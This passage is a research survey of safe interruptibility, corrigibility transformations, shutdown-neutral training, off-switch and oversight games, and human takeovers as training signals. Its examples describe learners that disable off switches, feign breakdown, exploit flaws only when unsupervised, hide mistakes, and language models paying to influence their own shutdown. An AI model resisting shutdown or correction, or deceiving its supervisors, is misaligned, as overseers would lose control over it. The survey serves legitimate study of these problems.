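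With several learners, a reward program also has to divide credit among them. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) studied this in the cooking game Overcooked and in a foraging game. In one kitchen, a counter separates a cook from a supplier, who has to pass the ingredients across it. The game's built-in bonuses include a reward of 5 for picking up any cooked soup, even one no customer ordered. Learners trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 episodes, all worthless.

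Their method gives the language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a fixed set of measurements. For Overcooked, a program replays a recorded moment twice, once with a cook acting and once with it standing still, and reports which choice the reward favours. For foraging, it reports how the reward divides credit between the learners. Final returns, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Reward | Separated kitchen | Shared pots | Foraging |
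|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Hand-written | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Same, with measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so part of the difference between the last two rows may be luck.

The revisions in the separated kitchen show that correcting local incentives does not ensure that learners behave as intended. Penalising worthless soups corrected the preferences the program measured, but the learners then earned nothing. They began to cooperate when the language model added a bonus for placing ingredients and gave the supplier a share. In a further test, the experimenters gave the supplier's share of this bonus to the cook without changing the team's total. The return fell from about 68 to 0.4 because the supplier stopped passing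 ingredients. This effect depends on each learner training on its own reward.

### Learners that stop short of the optimum

The hypergradient formula assumes that the learner has finished adapting. Suppose instead that the one-step learner starts at p = 0.5 with a payment of 0.8 and takes a single gradient step of size 0.1. As in the LIRPG example, p after that step increases with the payment at a rate of only 0.006, compared with 2.5 after full adaptation at β = 0.1. The slope of the designer's payoff with respect to the payment is −0.50 after the single step and 0.61 after full adaptation, so raising the payment benefits the designer only if the designer can wait for the learner to adapt.

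When a learner responds suboptimally, a designer that fits its model to observed behaviour may do better than one that relies on the learner's true reward. In the building test, Kusaka and colleagues made the learner react 35% less strongly than was optimal. RE-HG then achieved a return of −100, while the method given the true reward stayed near −152 because it kept predicting an optimal response. RE-HG's theorems do not cover such learners.

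Searches over reward programs score the policy that training actually produces, so they don't need to assume that the learner responds optimally. They show only that one reward scored best among a few dozen, for a particular learning algorithm and training length. Picking the best score also favours lucky runs. The reward that Urgun and Gungor selected for the separated kitchen scored 128.7 in the run that led them to choose it, but averaged 87.2 over five new runs of the same length. With twice as much training, its lead over the Eureka-style reward shrank from 22 points to 5, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −14 to 28.

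## What a learner learns from being interrupted

Besides changing rewards, a designer can interrupt the learner. An interruption changes how much reward the learner receives even if the designer adds none, and the learner may adapt to it as it would to an added reward or penalty.

### Reasons to avoid or seek an interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Sorting earns it 0.6, and carrying earns 1 because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it rains an operator shuts the robot down and takes it indoors, which earns it nothing. If each job takes one step, the expected reward for going outside is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. If it could disable its off switch, going outside would earn it 1, which is 0.4 more than sorting, so it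 would give up as much as 0.4 in reward to disable the switch.

Suppose instead that the operator also brings in two boxes and the robot gets credit for both. An interruption is now worth 2 to the robot, and an ordinary trip still 1. The robot would gain 1 by getting the operator to come out on a dry day too, for example by acting as if it had broken down.

Let q be the chance of an interruption, V the learner's value if it continues, and W its value after an interruption. The learner gains q(V − W) by preventing the interruption and (1 − q)(W − V) by making it certain. Unless V and W are equal, the learner has a reason to do one or the other.

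### Replacing the learner's action

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to override the learner's action, so that the interruption becomes part of the learner's behaviour and not part of its task. Their scheme has three components:

- a trigger I(s) between 0 and 1, which indicates whether state s calls for an interruption, for example because a robot is near a cliff or an operator has pressed a button
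- a probability θₜ that the learner obeys the trigger at step t, which rises towards 1
- an interruption policy σ, which chooses the actions during an interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff.

If the learner's own policy is π, it takes action a in state s with probability

θₜI(s) × σ(a | s) + (1 − θₜI(s)) × π(a | s).

The probability θₜ has to start below 1 because a learner that always obeyed might never try some actions. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, after n visits to a state, the learner explores at random with probability 1/√n and ignores the trigger with probability 1/√n, so both happen with probability 1/n. After 10,000 visits the learner obeys 99% of the time. But the sum of the 1/n probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the learner still tries every action infinitely often.

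A learner is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and interruption policy, there is some schedule with θₜ rising to 1 under which its own policy π becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. This means that the difference between the value of following π from step t onward without interruptions and the best possible value must shrink to zero as t grows. The learner must eventually act as if it will never be interrupted again, however many interruptions it has experienced.

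A learner that maximises its actual return can fail this test. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and there are two states. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the learner where it is. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the learner to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2. If the learner obeys at least half the time, choosing a is worth at most

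1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 1.75,

while always choosing b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The learner therefore stays in the first state, where it faces no interruptions, and its policy is worth 0.2 less than the best policy for the original task.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a learner makes this mistake depends on how it estimates the value of the next state. After a step that earns r and leads to s′, two standard methods move the Q-value of the action just taken towards

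- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q-value in s′
- Sarsa: r + γ × the Q-value of the action the learner actually takes in s′.

Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one. In the two-state example, it values the second state by the best action there, even if an interruption forces a worse one. Its Q-values in the first state converge to 2 for a and 1.9 for b, so it chooses a. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the policy it follows, including the interruptions, so it chooses b. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the update formula from the learner's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one.

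Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in finite MDPs where the learner can reach every state from every other, provided that rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the learner explores enough despite the interruptions. They prove a weaker version, in which only the average shortfall goes to zero, for an idealised, uncomputable learner that can master any computable deterministic environment. They present this result as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent learner would have to resist shutdown.

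The guarantee applies only in the long run, not early in training. It also covers only interruptions that replace the learner's actions. When an operator carries the robot indoors, the move is an ordinary change of state, which Q-learning will learn to avoid if it lowers the return. The same is true of an interruption that ends the game for good, which acts like extra discounting.

Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions unsolved. If a robot shuts down every night at 2am, it should finish or set aside its work beforehand, but a learner that acts as if no interruption will come has no reason to prepare.

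### Several learners, and an early test

A learner can also adapt to interruptions of other learners. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. The passenger in the front car often takes over and brakes, but is afraid to brake when the other car is close behind, so the rear car learns to tailgate.

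El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions still allow full exploration and do not affect what a learner infers from a given state and action. They do not require learners to reach an optimal policy, because with several learners the best policy for each depends on the others.

Suppose learners A and B each pick 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. B currently prefers 1 and picks 0 only 5% of the time, to explore. When A picks 0, it therefore earns a reward 5% of the time. If interruptions force B to pick 1 half the time, this rate falls to 2.5%, so A's estimate of the value of picking 0 depends on how often someone interrupts B. Q-learning does not prevent this if A records only its own actions.

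If A records both players' actions, the problem disappears, because matching always earns 1 and failing to match always earns 0. But ten learners with four actions each have about a million joint actions. Alternatively, every learner can receive a signal when an interruption occurs and discard that step. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works in their model, where an interruption can't depend on the outcome of the current step. If interruptions occurred only when a step led to a particular state, discarding those steps would make that state seem unreachable. With either remedy, interruptions can still influence which of several equilibria the learners reach.

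In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested single learners on a small grid. The learner received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. On the way, it had to pass through a cell with a 50% chance of holding it there until the episode ended. It could prevent this by taking a longer route over a button. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a more elaborate form of Q-learning, learned to ignore the interruptions, as the theory predicts. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption forced rather than the one it had chosen. Otherwise, Rainbow would have treated the interruption as a move that sometimes fails, which Q-learning takes into account.

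### When the environment changes the learner's actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the MDP to cover any such change. Its modified-action MDP adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the learner's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who checks how the learner would act in other states before letting it proceed. It can also represent a damaged motor or random noise.

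In an ordinary MDP, the standard learning rules all aim for the same optimal policy. With modified actions, they differ:

| Learning rule | Takes modifications into account? | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (next action drawn from the learner's own policy) | No | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (next action as it actually happened) | Only in later steps | Yes | No |
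| Evolution strategies (search over whole policies by total reward) | Yes | Yes | No |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for the unmodified MDP, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa corresponds to Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa. Whether a method ignores interruptions depends on which next action its update uses. It does not depend on whether the method is on-policy or off-policy, since virtual Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy.

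Empirical Sarsa accounts for future modifications but chooses its current action as if that action will not be modified. Sometimes no policy is consistent with this rule. When one exists, the method converges to the corresponding Q-values, given enough exploration.

The last two columns of the table show results from simplified versions of two grids by Leike and colleagues. In one, the learner can disable an off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random and it has trouble reaching the goal. The learners that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored both kinds of modification.

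A designer can get the desired behaviour in both cases by choosing which action the learner records. If it records the action that was executed, Q-learning ignores the modification. If it records the action it intended, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment's response and learns to avoid the whisky. The designer has this choice only when the modification depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state.

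In a third experiment, a supervisor tested each policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa still exploited the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose to work in the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. This policy earned the most reward, but Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learner because its behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

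### Rewarding a learner for accepting updates

A designer can also try to remove the learner's reason to resist by changing its reward. An early proposal, utility indifference, gives the learner enough reward at shutdown to make up for what it expects to lose. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes the known problem that the learner can gain by making itself too optimistic just before a shutdown.

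Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the learner no incentive to avoid shutdown or other changes to its goal that come through proper channels. Formally, the learner's best actions must be the same as they would be if such updates could not change its goal. To turn an ordinary goal into a corrigible one, the designer

1. lets the learner decide, along with each action, whether to accept or reject any update that arrives during that step, with no cost for rejecting
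2. estimates the Q-value of each action under the original goal, assuming that the learner rejects updates
3. gives the learner this Q-value as its reward, whether it accepts or rejects, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts
4. sets its discount factor to 0.

When the learner loses no reward by rejecting updates, its original goal gives it no reason to give up reward to block them in any other way. The third step then makes accepting updates slightly better than rejecting them. With a discount factor of 0, the learner maximizes only the reward for its current action, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later. It can still act with foresight because the Q-value already includes expected future rewards.

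Hudson's example is a variant of an earlier game about an off switch. The learner's best action is worth U, but a human wants to stop it. The learner can unplug the switch at a cost c, which is less than U. Alternatively, it can leave the switch alone and either obey or ignore a request to stop. With U = 1, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the values are:

| Learner's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
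|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, ignore requests | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the switch, obey requests | 0 | 1.05 |
| Unplug the switch, ignore requests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unplug the switch, obey requests | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Under the original goal, the learner ignores requests. If the designer forced it to obey without changing its goal, it would unplug the switch, because that earns it 0.9 instead of 0. Under the transformed goal, it leaves the switch alone and obeys. Any positive δ has this effect, because the bonus is the same for both actions and so does not change which is better.

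Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first update signal arrives, it performs as well by the original goal as the original goal itself. Several conditions apply:

- The original goal must not value its own preservation for its own sake.
- Rejecting updates must be free, and other ways of blocking them must cost something. If unplugging the switch cost nothing, the learner would be indifferent between unplugging it and leaving it alone.
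- For the result about performance, the environment must respond to actions in the same way whatever the learner's goal.

In practice, the designer must estimate the Q-values for a learner that rejects updates, although the trained learner accepts them. When no update signal arrives, accepting and rejecting have the same outcome, so the learner can use those steps as data. An error in the estimate can lead to a poor choice of action, but it cannot make rejecting look better than accepting, because both use the same estimate.

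Hudson tested the method on two grids. In the first, the learner earned 32 for reaching a goal but had to cross two cells, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One cell represented a proper shutdown and the other an improper one, and a button could disable each. The learner could also refuse a proper shutdown. The following results are for 64 training runs in which only the proper cell was active:

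| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the proper cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 7.8% | 0% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 7.8% | 0% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9.4% | 0% |
| No option to refuse | 1.6% | 79.7% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92.2% | 0% |

The acceptance rate of 92.2% is near the maximum possible, because the cell triggered a shutdown only 90% of the time. The learners that could not refuse usually disabled the cell, as the off-switch example predicts.

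The result for the reward of 128 is weaker evidence about incentives. Accepting shutdown would have earned those learners far more than reaching the goal, so they had failed to find the best policy. All the learners had first practised routes on which they always refused shutdown. The transformed reward gives its bonus at every step where the learner is willing to accept shutdown, while the reward of 128 comes only after an actual shutdown, so the learner has much less to learn from.

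In the second grid, the learner earned 1 for each piece of fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that replaced the learner's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. In the version with the most fruit, learners with the ordinary reward rejected about 95% of updates, while those with the transformed reward accepted about 98%. Learners that could not reject updates avoided supervised fruit and picked fewer pieces of ripe fruit.

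Learners given a large reward for being updated accepted about 96% of updates, but they often ignored ripe fruit next to them while looking for supervised fruit, because they had learned to seek the update. The transformation does not create this incentive, because its bonus does not depend on whether an update arrives.

Hudson also extends the method to learners that create other learners, where each learner can reject updates to the ones it creates. A learner that accepts updates can still cause harm before one arrives, and the designer still has to know what to change.

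### Making the learner neutral about how long it runs

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose training a learner to have no preference about when it shuts down. The learner should prefer runs that earn more reward among those of the same length, but choose at random between runs of different lengths.

Their reward function, DReST, applies to a series of runs in the same environment. The learner collects coins, and in run i a coin of value c gives a reward of

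λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series of the same length as this one, and k is the number of possible lengths. Dividing by m, the highest total coin value available in a run of this length, makes long and short runs equally rewarding at first.

For example, suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the learner has already chosen four short runs. In the fifth run, the reward is multiplied by 0.81 for a short run and by 1.23 for a long one. The learner cannot tell which run of the series it is in, so it cannot alternate between the lengths, and its best policy is to choose each with probability 1/2. In a series of two runs, a learner that collects all the available reward earns 1.949 on average if it always chooses the same length and 2.001 if it chooses at random.

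Thornley and colleagues measure the learner's usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coin value that the learner collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality is the entropy of the distribution over run lengths. They prove that in any series of more than one run, every policy that maximizes expected DReST return is maximally useful and maximally neutral.

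Thornley and colleagues say that a deployed learner chooses between uncertain prospects and can usually only change the probabilities of different lengths. They argue that under further plausible conditions, a neutral learner will never give anything up to change those probabilities, and so will not resist shutdown. This is their response to the concern that a learner that chooses lengths at random in training may be likely to resist shutdown half the time, but the theorem about DReST does not establish their conclusion.

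In the gridworld experiments that Thornley and colleagues published in 2025, simple learners trained with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, became both useful and neutral. They did not need many more runs than ordinary learners to learn to collect coins. Thornley and colleagues consider working with policy-gradient methods an advantage over safe interruptibility, which does not work with them. They also point out that a safely interruptible learner might still learn to resist shutdown in deployment, even if it was never rewarded for avoiding shutdown in training.

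The usefulness score does not penalise a learner for choosing short runs. In one of the grids, the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. A neutral learner averages 2.5 and a learner that always presses the button for more time gets 3, but both have the maximum usefulness of 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the neutral learner's loss can be arbitrarily large if long runs offer far more coins. However, with k equally likely lengths, a neutral learner that is otherwise optimal still gets at least 1/k of what it could get by always choosing the best length, or at least half when there are two lengths.

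Thorstad also argues that the trade-off may not be worthwhile, because there is still little evidence that learners would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. Hudson worries that a learner that acts as if it cannot affect how long it runs may base its choices on very unlikely cases, which could make it perform badly or still resist updates.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied DReST to neural networks. On test grids, learners trained with DReST had higher usefulness than ordinary learners, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. Usefulness is relative to run length, so the DReST learners did not necessarily collect more coins overall.

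Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the models in a new setting, where a model could pay a cost to influence when it would shut down:

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
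| Share of prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

A fully neutral learner would never pay, so average probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23 are still far from the goal. After training, the model almost never pays if it always gives its most likely answer, but it still pays about a quarter of the time if it samples according to its probabilities.

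## Choosing when to intervene

Research on safe interruptibility takes interruptions as given and studies how the learner adapts to them. In the games below, the player who intervenes has its own objective and chooses when to intervene, so the learner can also infer something about that objective from an intervention.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot, which is the learner here, has an action worth U to the human. It can take the action at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

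Suppose the learner believes that U is 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Its options are worth

- acting at once: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting, if the human knows U and decides correctly: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Waiting gains 0.3 because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the learner thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain shrinks as the learner becomes more confident. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 0.9 and waiting 0.95.

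The result depends on the human's decision being related to U. If the switch were triggered at random 30% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the learner would do better to disable the switch.

Human error weakens that connection. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × e = 0.7 − e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.3. When good and bad outcomes are equally large, as here, the learner should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the learner's best guess. A learner that is 95% sure should therefore wait only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

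People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To model this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human lets the action go ahead with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β = 0 describes a perfect human and a very large β one who tosses a coin. If the learner's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × (average slope of the human's response to U) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the learner's best guess).

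The first term measures how closely the human's decision follows U. The second is what the learner would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. For μ = 1 and σ = 1, the terms are:

| β | First term | Second term | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |

The zero in the middle row is exact. In this model the gain is positive whenever the human's noise, β, is less than σ²/(2|μ|), so this limit halves when the learner expects twice as much from its action. A human with β = 0.5 wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 12% of the time.

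A designer could get the learner to wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the learner would then make less use of what it knows about the human. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the learner was most valuable when its uncertainty was accurate, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduced its value more when there were more actions to choose from. The model assumes that the human's decision is the learner's only source of further information. If there were other sources, the learner might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

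### A safety agent that overrides actions

The human in the off-switch game has a say only if the learner waits. In DESTA, an algorithm from 2021 by some of the researchers behind ROSA, the designer can override any action. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, call the learner the Task Agent and the designer the Safety Agent. At each step, the learner proposes an action. The designer sees it, picks an alternative, and decides which of the two to carry out. If aₜ is the action carried out, the players maximise

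- learner: the expected sum of γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ)
- designer: the expected sum of γᵗ × [−L(sₜ, aₜ) − c × Iₜ]

Here L is the penalty for safety violations, Iₜ is 1 when the designer overrides and 0 otherwise, and c is a fixed penalty per override. Control theorists call this impulse control because the designer chooses separate moments to act and incurs a penalty each time.

If the learner proposes a and the designer's alternative is d, the designer's value W satisfies

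W(s) = max{ −L(s, d) − c + γE[W after d], −L(s, a) + γE[W after a] }.

The designer overrides when the first entry is larger. In one of the tests, entering a dangerous cell cost 10 and an override cost 0.1, so an override was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of entering one by more than 1 percentage point, other things being equal. Because W includes later costs, the designer may also override a step that is harmless in itself, such as a turn onto a dangerous road, since one override at the fork can cost less than many along the road.

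Mguni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed learner policy, value iteration and a version of Q-learning converge to the designer's best possible value. This suits a designer that supervises a finished policy. Because the learner's policy is fixed, the theorems establish a best response and not an equilibrium, although Mguni and colleagues also describe DESTA as reaching a stable point when both players train together.

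In the program, the learner trains with soft actor-critic on the actions carried out, and values later states as if it will keep following its own policy. Like the Q-learners that ignore interruptions, it can therefore keep proposing a shortcut that the designer always blocks, even if heading for the safe route from the start would earn it more. The program also uses a separate policy that learns when to override, instead of following the rule for overriding, because comparing the two estimated values made training unstable.

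The first test was a one-way network of routes. Reaching the goal earned 100, each step carried a penalty of 5, and each node in an unsafe zone had a 50% chance of a penalty of 100. DESTA learned the shortest safe route, worth 70, while six other methods went through the unsafe zone. It also made two existing policies safe: a shortest-path planner and a policy trained earlier on reward alone. On Lunar Lander, where drifting too far sideways counted as a violation, and on an icy grid with dangerous cells, DESTA had the lowest safety costs. The penalty for an override ranged from 0.1 to 5 between tasks, so users have to choose it for each environment, as with ROSA's switching cost.

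### Play or ask, trust or oversee

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, return control over deferring to the learner, but over many steps. The learner has a frozen policy that proposes an action in each state, and it learns only whether to play (act on the proposal) or ask. At the same moment, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
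| Learner plays | Proposed action | Proposed action |
| Learner asks | Proposed action | Human may substitute an action or shut the learner down |

The human's oversight has no effect unless the learner asks, so the learner's incentive to ask is crucial.

The main theorem applies to Markov potential games. In such a game, there is a single function Φ of both players' policies, and whenever one player changes its policy alone, its value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. This Φ is unrelated to the potentials in reward shaping. It follows that

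- learner's value = Φ(both policies) + A(human's policy)
- human's value = Φ(both policies) + B(learner's policy).

Overman and Bayati add an "ask-burden" assumption, that B does not fall when the learner switches from asking to playing in a state. Under this assumption, more autonomy that helps the learner does not harm the human. Suppose switching to playing does not lower the learner's value. The human's policy is the same, so A does not change and Φ cannot fall. Since B does not fall either, the human's value cannot fall.

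Without the assumption, it can. Suppose an assistant program is about to update a company's records, and the update is worth 2 to the assistant and 2 to its manager. Asking first causes a delay that lowers the assistant's payoff by 1. Being asked is worth 3 to the manager because she learns what is changing. If she oversees, she shuts the assistant down and the update does not happen.

| Moves | Assistant's value | Manager's value | Φ | B |
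|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play, with either response | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ask, trust | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ask, oversee | −1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

When one player alone changes strategy, that player's value and Φ change by the same amount, so this is a potential game. But B falls from 4 to 0 when the assistant switches from asking to playing. If the manager trusts the assistant, this switch raises the assistant's value by 1 and lowers the manager's by 3.

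A more worrying case is a learner that avoids asking because the human would stop it. Suppose an action is worth 1 to the learner and −2 to the human, and a shutdown is worth 0 to both. If the human oversees, the learner gains 1 by playing instead of asking, and the human loses 2. The theorem does not cover this case because the game has no Φ. Starting from ask and trust, the human gains 2 by overseeing, and the learner then gains 1 by playing. The human can then return to trusting, and after that the learner can return to asking, without changing either player's value. Φ would have risen by 3 even though both players are back at their starting choices, which is impossible.

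In a one-step game like this, Φ exists only if a shutdown lowers the learner's payoff by exactly as much as it lowers the human's. Requiring a potential therefore means assuming much of the alignment that the theorem is meant to establish. Overman and Bayati also prove an approximate version for rewards that consist of a shared term and private terms of at most κ. If the learner gains by switching to playing, the switch can then lower the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 4 for κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

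### A shared reward for safety and effort

The simplest way to get a potential game is to give both players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small amounts for asking and overseeing. It leaves out the reward for the original task, which the human may not know. The players' values are then identical, so the main theorem becomes trivial. Overman and Bayati also prove a second theorem, that the best joint policy is safe and uses as little oversight as possible.

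The original version of that theorem relied on a large enough penalty for violations, but any fixed penalty has little effect on the expected total if a violation is unlikely enough. In the first experiment, the penalties were 50 for a violation, 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Asking and overseeing at every step would add up to a discounted penalty of 15, three times the expected penalty from a 10% chance of one violation. The revised version therefore makes safety a strict requirement and minimises oversight among safe policies.

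The players may also fail to find the best joint policy. If the human always trusts, asking incurs a penalty and changes nothing else. If the learner always plays, the same is true of overseeing. So never asking and never overseeing is an equilibrium, even when the proposed action is unsafe. A proof that learning converges to some equilibrium does not rule out convergence to this one.

In the experiment, the players learned to coordinate. Overman and Bayati trained a policy to cross a 15 × 15 grid with four rooms, froze it, and then put a random quarter of the open cells off limits. When the learner asked and the human player oversaw, the program carried out a random safe action. The players learned separately by policy gradient, and violations fell to zero. At first the learner asked often and the human often oversaw. From about the 3,500th of 10,000 rounds, they did so mainly near forbidden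 cells. The learner still reached the goal, but by a longer route, because the random safe actions were not chosen to move it toward the goal.

The revision adds tool-use tasks in which language models play both roles. After training, the learner asked in 99.4% of risky states and the overseer intervened in 99.8%, averaged over ten runs. In safe states, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. No person took part in either experiment, so they don't show whether a human supervisor would settle into the same division of labour.

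### Two learners unsure of the game

The Oversight Game's shared reward assumes that the human can specify what is unsafe. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two learners, which are again unsure of the payoffs. Each can take one of two actions or ask the human. The model is a Bayesian game, in which the learners assign probabilities to the games they might be playing and maximise their expected payoffs. The human knows which game it is and gives the right instruction with probability p.

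In one version, a program defends a computer network against an adversary, and only the defender can ask. Suppose the right response to an attack is worth 4 and the wrong one 2, and the defender is 80% sure which is right. Acting alone is worth 3.6 on average, and asking is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The defender should therefore ask only if p is above 0.8, which is the same comparison of error rates as in the off-switch game. Dable-Heath and colleagues prove that when p = 1, the defender should ask whenever it is uncertain which response is better. When p = 1/2, asking is at best as good as acting alone, and when p = 0, the defender never asks.

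When both learners can ask the human, and each has an action that is best whatever the other does but is unsure only which action that is, a more reliable human makes them more willing to ask. Dable-Heath and colleagues also tested learners that might instead be playing a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action always depends on the other's. For some beliefs, a learner then asked more often as the human became less reliable. A likely reason is that in games like rock-paper-scissors each learner randomises in the proportions that keep the other indifferent, so its own benefit from asking does not determine how often it asks.

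Asking carries no penalty in this model, so a learner with a perfect supervisor has no reason to act alone while any uncertainty remains. The equilibria also don't describe what happens during training, and Dable-Heath and colleagues raise the possibility that learners could adapt to avoid asking.

### Takeovers as training signals

People who train robots often watch them and take over when something goes wrong. The learner can treat the takeover as a penalty, so nobody has to write a detailed reward. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds a penalty to the task reward at the first step of each takeover. It does not penalize the following steps, because the human is driving and the learner's actions do not cause those states.

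RLIF, a later method, does not use the task reward. *MILE* (2025) describes this approach as giving the learner a negative reward at an intervention and zero everywhere else. If the negative reward is −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, an action that leads to a takeover one step later has a Q-value of −0.9, and one that leads to a takeover three steps later has a Q-value of −0.729. The learner therefore comes to avoid the actions that lead up to a takeover. Because the method relies only on when the human intervenes, the corrections themselves do not have to be good.

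Here the agent learns from wanting to avoid interruption, an incentive that safe interruptibility tries to remove. It learns the right behavior only if the human notices mistakes, since it can also prevent takeovers by making its mistakes hard to see.

*Res-HIL* (2026) keeps the task reward and directly penalises the steps before a takeover. The last step gets the largest penalty, and earlier steps get progressively smaller ones because they are less certain to have contributed to the takeover. The penalties apply only to the first few takeovers in an episode, so that they do not outweigh the task reward, which comes only with success.

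How much a human takeover reveals depends on the person. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it trained on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, which suggests that the timing of a takeover is informative. Their corrections were less reliable. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by the values of a fully trained policy.

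Since stalled progress is what prompts people to step in, a program can watch for it too. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained one to take over from a robot arm before a human has to. It estimates a value Vₜ between 0 and 1 for how close the robot is to finishing, and calculates a risk score

Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) × sum over recent steps of wⁱ × (ε − change in V, i steps ago).

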